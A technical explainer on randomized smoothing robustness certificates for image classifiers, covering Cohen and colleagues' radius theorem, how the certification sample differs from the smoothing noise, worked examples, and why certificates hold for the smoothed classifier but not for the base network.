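# The two layers of probability in randomized smoothing robustness certificates

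## Background: smoothed classifiers and where randomness enters

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier, a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, provably insensitive to small changes in its input. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary trained network on each noisy copy, and takes the label that the network returns most often. It also calculates a distance for each input and guarantees that no change smaller than this distance can alter the majority label. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers. Because a computer can try only finitely many noisy copies of an image, the guarantee comes with a confidence level, such as 99.9%, and it is easy to misread what that percentage refers to.

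### Adversarial perturbations and Euclidean distance

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a change to those numbers chosen so that the altered image x + δ looks just like the original x to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake the sign for a yield sign.

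An attacker searches for the perturbation δ, usually by following the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, instead of drawing it at random. A network that classifies accurately under random noise can still fail against a perturbation found this way, so a guarantee against adversarial perturbations has to hold for every δ of a given size.

Size here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the main source for the method in its present form, gives examples of scale with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, it would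 change each number by about two thirds of one brightness level.

Euclidean distance is a convenient but only partial measure of whether two images look the same. A slight rotation changes almost every pixel value in a photograph, so the distance is large even though a viewer barely notices the change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that certificates based on such distances are unlikely to cover geometric changes like this one.

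### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most defences against adversarial perturbations are empirical. Their designers attack the defended network with the best methods they know and report how often it still labels images correctly. The most successful of these defences, adversarial training, generates perturbed images during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. But a good result shows only that a particular attack failed to find a perturbation that causes an error.

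Defences without proofs have a poor record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine from a single machine-learning conference and broke six completely and one partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more, even though the designers had already tried attacks adapted to their own systems. Surviving an attack is still some evidence of robustness, and the version of adversarial training that Athalye and colleagues tested was as robust as its designers had claimed. But it doesn't prove that every other attack would fail. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper mostly about language models, still describe robustness to small bounded perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

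A certified defence proves that, for a given input x, the classifier's label is constant within some region, often a ball of some radius around x. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on how an attacker finds the perturbation δ. Some certification methods are exact and determine whether a label-changing perturbation exists within the radius, while others are conservative and sometimes fail to certify an input that is in fact safe. Randomized smoothing is conservative, but it is attractive in practice because it needs only the labels that the network returns, so it works with networks of any design and size.

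A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that receives a different label, but it contains no information about whether the current label is correct. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, states explicitly that the certified label may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Smoothing would certify every input to it. They add that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong label.

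### One image, many noisy copies, one majority class

Suppose we want to classify a photograph of a hummingbird. We make many copies of it and add fresh noise to each copy by drawing a separate random number for every number in the image, from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, and adding it on. We then run each noisy copy through the trained network and record the label. Most copies are labelled "hummingbird", some are labelled as another bird, and a few as something unrelated. The smoothed answer is "hummingbird" because it is the most common label.

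Each part of this picture has a name. The trained network is the base classifier, f. The static is the smoothing noise, written ε, and its standard deviation per coordinate is the noise level, σ, which the designer picks once and uses for every input. The function that returns the majority label is the smoothed classifier, g. In symbols,

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

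The last expression means that every coordinate of ε is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

The pile of copies misleads in one respect. The definition of g refers to all possible noise, weighted by how likely it is, and no finite pile enters into it. Although the recipe has noise in it, g is therefore an ordinary deterministic function: the same image always has the same g(x). (Cohen and colleagues leave g undefined where two classes tie exactly for first place.)

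The top-class probability, p_A, is also fixed. It is the exact probability that f returns g's class on a noisy copy of x. If f labels 83 out of 100 noisy copies "hummingbird", then 83% is an estimate of p_A, and another hundred copies might give 79% or 86%. As the number of copies grows, the estimate converges to p_A.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of a 224 by 224 colour image typically lies at a Euclidean distance of about 194 from the original, while the adversarial perturbations have lengths of around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest one interpretation, that the large random change "drowns out" the small adversarial one. Moving the original image by a distance of 1 can change the vote shares by only a limited amount, so a class that wins by a wide enough margin keeps its lead.

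The certified radius, R, is the Euclidean distance around x within which g's answer is claimed not to change. A theorem gives R in terms of the noise level and the top-class probability, and R grows with both.

Nobody can evaluate g or p_A exactly for a neural network, because that would require calculating how much of the noise distribution falls in each of the regions into which the network divides its input space, and those regions are too intricate. Monte Carlo sampling instead estimates p_A by running f on a finite number n of noisy copies of the input. *RRISE* (2026) proposes a faster substitute but still describes sampling as the standard approach.

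### Where the method came from

Several researchers had tried voting over noisy copies as a defence before anyone proved a guarantee for it. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof with their system, PixelDP, using differential privacy. This technique protects individual records in a database by adding randomness to a computation, so that changing one record can alter the probabilities of the possible outputs only by a bounded amount. PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a small change to the pixels can shift the average scores only by a limited amount, a label with a large enough lead keeps the highest score. PixelDP averages the network's scores, whereas later versions count the predicted labels, and it can add the noise either to the image or at an early layer of the network.

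The PixelDP paper already separated the two layers of probability. It notes that the stability bound has no failure probability when the average scores are known exactly. There is a chance of error only because a program has to estimate those averages from samples, and taking more samples can make that chance as small as desired.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, then replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This let them prove a larger radius for the same vote. They handled sampling error more crudely, computing 95% confidence intervals for the two leading probabilities and multiplying their reported accuracy by 95%.

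In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a radius that is the largest possible given only f's class probabilities under noise. Their analysis did not use differential privacy, so they dropped the name PixelDP and called the operation randomized smoothing. They also published two sampling procedures, CERTIFY, which returns a class and a radius, and PREDICT, which returns only a class and takes less computation. Either can abstain, meaning it returns no answer, when the sample is inconclusive. The certification procedure remains in use largely unchanged. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to the compact fingerprints that platforms use to match images, follows the same steps and calls them standard randomized smoothing.

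### The random draws

By the time smoothing begins, the base classifier is finished. Training it involved plenty of random numbers, often including Gaussian noise on the training images, but the certificate takes f as given and its proof holds however f came about. Three uses of randomness are left:

- The smoothing noise in the definition of g: ε is random, while f, x and σ are fixed, so that g(x) and p_A are fixed too, though unknown.
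- The sample drawn once to certify: the noisy copies that CERTIFY happens to draw are random, and with them the class and radius it reports, while g and p_A stay as they were.
- The fresh sample drawn at each deployed prediction: the new noisy copies and the majority vote over them are random, while the input, g's answer to it and any certificate issued earlier are fixed.

No machine performs the first of these draws, because the definition averages over every value that ε could take. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) accordingly describes smoothing as converting a probabilistic separation between classes into a deterministic guarantee over a Euclidean ball. Machines do perform the other two draws, at different times. CERTIFY draws two batches in a single run, a small one to guess the leading class and a larger one to estimate its probability.

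The noise drawn at prediction time matters to an attacker in a way the certification sample does not. In the usual threat model, which Athalye and colleagues spell out, the attacker knows the network, the defence and the distribution of the noise, but not the particular noise the system will draw. The attacker must therefore choose x + δ before knowing the result of the vote.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with "probability at least 1 − α over the randomness in CERTIFY", if CERTIFY does not abstain, then "g predicts ĉ_A within radius R around x", where ĉ_A is the class CERTIFY returned. This probability refers only to the random sample drawn for certification. The symbol α is the failure probability, an upper limit on how often the procedure issues a false statement, and 1 − α is the confidence level. The statement about g involves only the smoothing noise, which the definition of g already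 averages over.

The failure probability α applies to the sample drawn during certification, not to the perturbation, so α = 0.001 does not mean that one perturbation in a thousand gets through. If the certificate is true, no perturbation shorter than R changes g's answer. If the certification sample was unlucky, the claimed radius may be too large, and an attacker may find a perturbation within it that changes the answer. The certificate does not cover the sample drawn at prediction time, so a deployed system can hold a true certificate for an image and still return a different class or abstain on an unlucky draw.

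## The Gaussian noise that defines the smoothed classifier

In simple cases, we can calculate the probability in the definition of g without drawing any noise. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the base classifier f labels every number above zero "positive" and every other number "negative". Let x = 1 and the noise level σ = 1. A noisy copy x + ε is then "positive" whenever ε is greater than −1, and a table of the Gaussian distribution gives the probability of this as 84.13%. The calculation therefore always gives p_A = 0.8413 and g(1) = "positive".

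For a neural network, p_A can't be calculated exactly in practice, but it is still a fixed number. It is the probability that f returns g's class when Gaussian noise is added to x. A certificate calculated from the true p_A would have no failure probability, because the radius R follows from p_A by mathematical deduction.

### Theorem 1

The theorem also uses the runner-up probability, p_B, and the function Φ. The runner-up probability is the highest probability that f, on noisy copies of x, gives to any class other than g's class. Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8413) = 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

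Suppose that f returns the class c_A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and returns every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_B is below p_A. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues then guarantees that g(x + δ) = c_A for every perturbation δ whose Euclidean length ‖δ‖ is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The theorem makes no assumptions about f, which need not be smooth and could even give random answers. The theorem also holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B, although the radius is then smaller. It can therefore be used with sampled estimates.

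The probabilities of all the other classes add up to 1 − p_A, so p_B can never be larger than that. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B, and using the symmetry Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), gives the shorter form that CERTIFY uses:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This version needs only one probability, but it gives a positive radius only when p_A is above one half, and even then the radius can be smaller than the one from the full formula. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.38 and the short one gives 0.13. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2, the full formula gives 0.15 and the short one gives no positive radius. Cohen and colleagues accepted this loss because, in their experience, the probability outside the top class usually goes to a single runner-up. In that case p_B is close to 1 − p_A and the two formulas nearly agree.

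### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. For a fixed perturbation δ, changing the input from x to x + δ shifts the noise distribution by δ but leaves the network's decision regions where they are. Let S be the set of inputs that f labels c_A. The original distribution assigns probability p_A to S, and the proof has to find the smallest probability that the shifted distribution could assign to S. Only p_A is known about S, which could have any shape and lie in any direction from x.

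Consider how the move changes the probability density at a single point z. The density of the moved cloud divided by the density of the original cloud is

exp(δᵀz/σ² + a constant),

where δᵀz, the dot product of δ and z, measures how far z lies in the direction of δ. This ratio rises steadily in the direction of the move and doesn't change at all sideways. Points ahead of the cloud gain density and points behind it lose density.

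Among sets with share p_A of the original cloud, the one with the smallest share of the moved cloud therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These points form a half-space, the region behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Any other set with the same original share must leave out part of the half-space and include an equally probable part of the space beyond the boundary. Every point beyond the boundary has a higher ratio than every point behind it, so this exchange can only increase the set's share of the moved cloud.

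The argument is known in statistics as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the most powerful test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from compares the ratio of their densities with a threshold. In the smoothing proof, the two distributions are the original cloud and the moved one, and f takes the place of the test.

What remains is to locate the boundary. Measured along the direction of δ, the cloud is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to contain a share p_A of it, the boundary has to lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. The perturbation brings the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖. Dividing by σ converts the distance into standard deviations, so the share of the moved cloud that is still in the half-space is

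Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Every base classifier with the given p_A returns c_A on noisy copies of x + δ with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). With two classes, g still returns c_A at x + δ as long as this bound is above one half. Φ exceeds one half exactly when its argument is positive, which here means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With more than two classes, the proof also has to limit how much probability a rival class can gain. A symmetric argument shows that a class with probability p_B at x has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ) at x + δ. In the worst case, the rival's region is a half-space and δ moves the noise distribution straight towards it. Requiring the lowest possible probability of c_A to exceed the rival's highest possible probability gives the full formula with both p_A and p_B.

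The result depends on δ only through its length, so the certified region is a ball. It doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because the calculation involves only the noise along the direction of δ. A fixed radius is a smaller change relative to a 224 by 224 image than to a 56 by 56 one, which could make the method weaker for large images. Cohen and colleagues reply that a high-resolution image remains recognisable under stronger noise, so the designer can choose a larger σ and obtain a larger radius.

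### A worked example

If σ = 0.5 and the network gives the majority label to 99% of all possible noisy copies (p_A = 0.99), the short formula gives R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. The half-space formula also gives the lowest probability that the top class could have at each distance up to R.

| Distance from x | Distance divided by σ | Lowest possible top-class probability |
|---|---|---|
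| 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 90.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 79.6% |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 62.8% |
| 1.10 | 2.2 | 55.0% |
| 1.163 | 2.33 | 50.0% |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 43.1% |

Moving the first 0.5 lowers the top class's probability by at most about 8 percentage points, and moving the next 0.5 lowers it by up to another 28. The output of g stays the same throughout, because g returns the class with the highest probability, whether that probability is 99% or 51%. Beyond 1.163, the lowest possible value of the top class's probability falls below one half. That class might still be the most probable there, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

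The older proofs give smaller radii from the same information. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the differential-privacy bound behind PixelDP gives a radius of about 0.28, and the Rényi-divergence bound of Li and colleagues gives about 0.95. The smoothed classifier is the same in all three cases, so the radii differ only because some proofs give tighter bounds than others.

A larger radius requires p_A very close to one. At the same noise level, p_A = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and p_A = 0.999 gives 1.55, but a radius of 2 needs p_A of about 0.99997. The radius is infinite only when p_A equals one, which means that f returns the same class almost everywhere, because Gaussian noise can reach any point in the space.

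Raising σ increases R proportionally if p_A stays fixed, but stronger noise also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by counting the test images that received both the correct label and a certified radius of at least a chosen size. For a radius of 0.5, the best noise level was σ = 0.25, and 49% of the images passed. For a radius of 3.0, the best noise level was σ = 1.0, and 12% passed. With no radius required, the smoothed classifier's accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

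### The same bound as a speed limit

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius with a shorter proof. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance changes its value by at most L times that distance. For any class c, let p_c(x) be the probability that f returns c on a noisy copy of x. Salman and colleagues proved that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of x.

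After Φ⁻¹ converts a class probability into standard deviations, the converted value can rise or fall by at most one for each distance σ that the input moves. The top class starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the runner-up at Φ⁻¹(p_B). If the top class falls and the runner-up rises as fast as possible, the gap between them shrinks by two for every σ. The two classes therefore cannot meet before the input has moved σ times half the gap, which is the R of Theorem 1. In the worked example, the gap is 4.65 and σ is 0.5, so R is 0.5 × 4.65 / 2 ≈ 1.16, as before.

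Converting the probability into standard deviations gives a much larger certified radius. Salman and colleagues also derived a simpler Lipschitz bound on the probability p_c, but it cannot certify a radius above about 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote, and would give only 0.31 in the worked example. The simpler bound allows the probability to fall at the same rate everywhere, but a probability near 99% can only fall slowly at first, as the table shows.

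This version of the result also holds more generally, for any function with values between zero and one. It therefore covers smoothed classifiers that average the network's scores, as PixelDP does, as well as those that count labels. The proof again uses half-spaces, because they produce the steepest possible slope at each value of p_c.

### What it means for the bound to be tight

Cohen and colleagues call their radius tight, and their paper proves this in two senses. Theorem 2 shows that no larger radius can be deduced from the class probabilities alone. If p_A + p_B is at most one, then for any perturbation δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these probabilities at x whose smoothed version does not return c_A at x + δ. The proof reuses the half-space classifier from Theorem 1, which has this property.

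No proof can therefore derive a larger radius from σ, p_A and p_B alone, because certifying even one perturbation outside the ball would be wrong for some base classifier consistent with those values. But the classifier in Theorem 2 depends on the chosen perturbation and may be very different from the trained network, so the theorem doesn't show that the trained network has a weakness just outside the ball.

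A two-class linear classifier computes wᵀx + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and picks the class according to whether the result is positive or negative. Its boundary is flat, so p_A has an exact formula, Φ(|wᵀx + b| / (σ‖w‖)). Substituting this into Theorem 1 cancels the noise level and gives R = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖, which is the distance from x to the boundary. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier, so g and f are the same function, and for every length greater than R some perturbation of that length changes the label. The example at the start of this section used a linear classifier with x = 1 and the boundary at zero, and the formula gives σΦ⁻¹(0.8413) = 1.

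A neural network is not linear, and for a general base classifier the certified radius can be smaller than the true one by any amount. Proposition 6 in the same paper shows this with single-number inputs and σ = 1. The base classifier returns "inner" on an interval centred on zero and "outer" everywhere else. Suppose the interval runs from −0.668 to 0.668. A noisy copy of x = 0 then lands outside it with probability 0.504, so g(0) = "outer", and Theorem 1 certifies a radius of only 0.01.

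Yet g returns "outer" for every input. An interval of fixed width is most likely to contain the noisy input when the noise is centred on its middle, so "outer" is least likely at x = 0. Its probability rises to about 68% at x = 1 and about 91% at x = 2. The true radius is therefore infinite. Theorem 1 cannot certify this, because the output of a half-space classifier with the same p_A of 0.504 would change just past 0.01. Cohen and colleagues adjust the interval's width to make the certified radius as small as they like while g stays constant.

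### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Experiments can show where a real network falls between these extremes. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier g with σ = 0.25. For each correctly classified image, they certified a radius R and searched for a perturbation that would change g's prediction. The search took 20 steps along the gradient of the network's average loss under noise, which they estimated from 1,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. It succeeded for 17% of the images with perturbations of length up to 1.5R, and for 53% with lengths up to 2R. They did not test any limit closer to R than 1.5R.

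These figures are only a lower limit on how often a label-changing perturbation exists. To change g's answer, an attacker must make some other class at least as probable as the correct one across the noisy copies. The search instead maximised the average loss, which a few noisy copies with very large losses can dominate even if the vote hardly changes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this was the wrong objective, and they leave effective attacks on smoothed classifiers outside the paper's scope.

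Salman and colleagues corrected the objective by averaging the network's class probabilities over the noise before calculating the loss. They tried their attack on Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With a single noisy copy per step, the attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. Using more copies, up to about 128, made it stronger and narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. At least part of the apparent safety margin beyond R therefore came from a weak attack. Some of the margin also comes from sampling, because CERTIFY uses a lower bound on p_A and so reports a smaller R than the true p_A would give.

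### Certifying with more than p_A

Theorem 2 rules out a larger radius only for proofs that use nothing but the class probabilities at x. The definition of g also fixes other quantities, such as the gradient of p_A, which gives the direction in which the top-class probability rises fastest as the input moves, and how fast it rises. The gradient depends on f only through the labels f returns. It equals the average of ε over all noise, with ε replaced by zero whenever f returns another class, divided by σ².

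*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, by Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, derives a radius from both p_A and its gradient. The half-space usually has the wrong gradient, so it can no longer be the worst case, which is instead a slab between two parallel planes. The radius is never smaller than that of Cohen and colleagues, and the two are equal only for a linear classifier. In the interval example, the gradient at x = 0 is zero by symmetry, and the radius increases from 0.01 to about 0.14, still far below the true radius, which is infinite.

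Mohapatra and colleagues show that all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier's class probabilities at a single point determine those probabilities everywhere. Someone who knew every derivative at x could therefore, in principle, calculate the exact safe region, provided that g counts as abstaining wherever no class reaches one half. In practice, even the gradient is hard to estimate in a space with many dimensions, and they had to design new estimators because the obvious ones needed far too many samples. Derivative information also helps least where p_A is already high. In their experiments, the gains were small for the ordinary Euclidean radius and larger for perturbations confined to a single colour channel. The simpler formula gives up little, which helps to explain why certification still relies on it.

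*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines where the formula stops being valid. The half-space argument follows the probability of one fixed set as the noise cloud moves. The paper considers systems that discard some of the noisy copies before the vote, for instance those on which the network is not confident. Suppose such a system discards nine copies out of ten and one label wins 90% of the remainder. Only 9% of the noise both survives the filter and receives that label. Setting p_A = 0.9 would be invalid because 90% is a ratio whose denominator, the share of copies that survive, changes when the input moves.

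They give an example in which the resulting certificate is false. The inputs are again single numbers with σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which f labels 0, and copies above 1, which f labels 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 receives 57.6% of the surviving votes, for which the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. Every probability in the example is exact, so the error does not come from sampling.

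The remedy is to go back to fixed sets. A noisy copy has probability 0.184 of surviving and receiving label 0, and 0.136 of surviving and receiving label 1. Using these as p_A and p_B in the full formula of Theorem 1 gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The short formula can't certify a radius here because p_A is well below one half. Khilji and colleagues also found that labels changed inside the radius claimed by a publicly released confidence filter, which computed its radii from the surviving votes alone.

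Theorem 1 applies unchanged if the system performs the same fixed operation on every noisy copy and discards none, because the operation becomes part of f. Clipping pixel values back into the valid range is one example. Khilji and colleagues also prove that the usual formula remains valid for the surviving votes when the filter keeps a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The filter in their counterexample keeps two pieces with a gap between them, so the set is not convex.

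## Why the certificate does not cover the base network

The radius theorem is about the smoothed classifier g, and the base network f enters it only through p_A and p_B. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes smoothing as replacing a deterministic classifier with a noise-averaged one, and the guarantee applies to the replacement. The certificate does not hold for f, even close to the certified image, and a calculation of distances shows why.

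### Where the noisy copies land

With σ = 0.25, the noise changes each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image by about 0.25. The squared changes average 0.0625 and add up to about 9,408, so a typical noisy copy is at a Euclidean distance of √9,408 ≈ 97 from the original. The standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.18, because large and small draws balance out over so many coordinates. Practically every copy is between 96 and 98 away from the original.

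A typical certified radius at this noise level is around 0.5, which requires a p_A of about 0.977. The probability that a noisy copy lands within 0.5 of the image is below 10^-311,000, so in practice sampling will never produce one that close.

Suppose we change f so that it returns "toaster" everywhere in the ball of radius 0.5 around a photograph of a hummingbird, including at the photograph itself, and leave it unchanged elsewhere. This changes p_A by less than the tiny probability above, so CERTIFY would issue the same certificate as before. The certificate would be true, because g still returns "hummingbird" throughout the ball even though f returns "toaster" there. Even if f were wrong at every point within a distance of 96 from the photograph, p_A would change by only about one part in a hundred million.

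Noisy copies 97 away from x can prove something about a perturbation δ of length 0.5 because the proof compares two votes among such copies, one over the noise around x and one over the noise around x + δ. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in any single direction, so the two noise distributions overlap heavily when δ is short. They share 84% of their probability when δ has length 0.1, and 32% when it has length 0.5. The label that f gives to x + δ itself doesn't affect either vote, because a single point has zero probability under the noise.

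No real network has a hole cut into it like this, but ordinary networks show a milder form of the same mismatch. They label most randomly perturbed images correctly and still fail on nearby images chosen by an attacker. Cohen and colleagues note that several earlier papers used a network's accuracy under random noise as a proxy for its resistance to attack. Smoothing uses f's accuracy under noise to build a different classifier, and the proof is about that classifier, so it doesn't rely on a connection between f's accuracy under noise and f's own resistance to attack.

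### The linear exception

The hole is impossible if f is a two-class linear classifier, because smoothing leaves f unchanged. A Gaussian centred on one side of a flat boundary has more than half of its probability on that side, so the majority label is the label at the centre, and any certificate for g also holds for f. The distant copies are informative about f in this case because a linear classifier cannot be wrong in a small ball and right far away in every direction.

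The exception does not extend to three classes, even if the scores stay linear. For example, three classes could have the scores −x, 0.3 and x for a single-number input x, with the highest score winning. The middle class wins between −0.3 and 0.3, so f returns it at x = 0.1. With σ = 1, however, only 23% of noisy copies of 0.1 fall in that interval, while 42% fall above it and 34% below. The smoothed classifier therefore returns the class with score x, and Theorem 1 certifies that answer within a radius of 0.1, even though f returns the middle class at every point within that radius.

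### Running the network once

A system that runs f once on the incoming image has no certificate, whatever CERTIFY returned for g. This shortcut is tempting because a single run takes far less computation than a vote over hundreds or thousands of noisy copies. Checking beforehand that f and g agree on the clean image x does not restore the guarantee, because an attacker submits x + δ, and the theorem does not rule out f giving x + δ a different label.

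A certificate also does not carry over to a different noise level, because the definition of g includes σ. Votes at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 belong to two different smoothed classifiers. Similarly, a developer who quotes f's accuracy on clean images next to g's certified radii is reporting on two different classifiers, and f's clean accuracy is usually higher than g's.

### What smoothing costs

Theorem 1 holds for any f, but g is only useful if f can classify images correctly under heavy noise. Ordinary training does not prepare f for this, because it uses no noisy images, and noisy images hardly overlap with natural ones in the input space. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same σ they later used for certification.

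*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares results for three earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, with and without noise in training. It measures perturbations by the sum of the absolute changes instead of by Euclidean distance. At a radius of 0.5, the methods certified the correct label for 10% to 13% of the images when the networks were trained only on clean images, and for 56% to 70% when they were trained with noise.

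With ten classes, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. For one of the methods, the figure without noise training falls only from 10.6% to 7.1% as the radius grows from 0.5 to 3.0. This would fit a network that gives nearly every noisy image the same label. The smoothed version of such a network would be very stable and have large, valid certificates, but it would classify only about one image in ten correctly.

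Training on noisy images does not recover all the lost accuracy, because the noise also destroys information. At σ = 1.0, the noise's standard deviation equals the full range from black to white. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.0.

A better f can recover part of the loss without changing the theorem. Salman and colleagues trained f on noisy versions of images that they had first perturbed to fool g, and raised the share of ImageNet images certified correctly at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. They also tried ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the images to fool f. This made f hard to attack, but the certified accuracy of g was noticeably worse than with their own method.

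### How researchers build the base classifier now

Many recent systems put a denoiser in front of the classifier. *Beyond Classification* (2025) lists the steps: add Gaussian noise to the image, remove it with a pretrained diffusion model, and classify the result. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, so it can already do the denoising that the base classifier needs. The certificate stays valid because the denoiser counts as part of f. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes f(x + ε) as the classifier's label for denoise(x + ε). The certificate applies to the smoothed version of f, so it does not cover f itself or the ready-made classifier inside f when either is run on its own.

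Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoised image equals the original plus a remainder proportional to the error in the model's noise estimate. When the remainder is large, the classifier receives an image unlike any in its training data. The researchers search for noise that makes the remainder especially likely to cause misclassification, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. For ImageNet, their f is a diffusion model with 552 million parameters followed by BEiT-v2, an image classifier with 87 million.

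Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, do not use a separate denoiser. They train one vision transformer, a standard type of image network, to represent an image in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels. They then fine-tune it on labelled noisy images, once for each σ. Certification takes thousands of noisy copies, and each copy needs only one pass through one network. With 10,000 copies per image, their smaller model took 6 seconds to certify an image, compared with almost four minutes for a diffusion model followed by a classifier.

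The next table compares these two systems with the 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues. Each percentage is the share of ImageNet test images that received the correct label and a certified radius of at least the size shown, at the best noise level for that radius.

| Certified radius | ResNet-50 trained on noisy images (2019) | Single vision transformer (2025) | Diffusion model and BEiT-v2 (2025) |
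|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 67% | 77.4% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51.2% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 32.6% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 25.0% | 38% |
| Images tested | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Noisy copies per image | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The last column has the highest figures but the weakest test, with only 100 images. At that sample size, a measured 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so part of the column's lead could be luck. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracies on ImageNet, using the large image models CLIP and SigLIP 2. It calculates the radius from a robustness score for the network's internal features instead of from p_A, so its figures don't belong in the same ranking.

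Smoothing still lowers accuracy, though by less than it used to. Hedayatnia and colleagues' system is 79% accurate on unaltered images at the lower of their two noise levels and 68% at the higher. That 11-point drop is nearly as large as the 13-point drop in 2019, from 57% to 44%, for the same doubling of σ. Lei and colleagues placed a ready-made classifier with 81.35% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set behind a diffusion model and smoothed it. The resulting system was right on 76.2% of their 500 test images. Larger classifiers start with higher accuracy. The BEiT model used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reaches 88.6%, but that figure, like the 81.35%, is for the classifier alone on clean images.

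### Wrong labels and images altered beforehand

Even when a system runs g as intended and the certificate for its answer is true, the answer can be wrong. Cullen and colleagues base their case against current certification practice on this possibility. They argue that because wrong labels can also receive certificates, the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. The usual description of a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example assumes that the input is clean and correctly labelled.

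For the constant classifier, which gives every input the same class with probability 0.75, Theorem 1 certifies a radius of about 0.67σ at every point. These certificates are correct, because the label does not depend on the image and is therefore stable.

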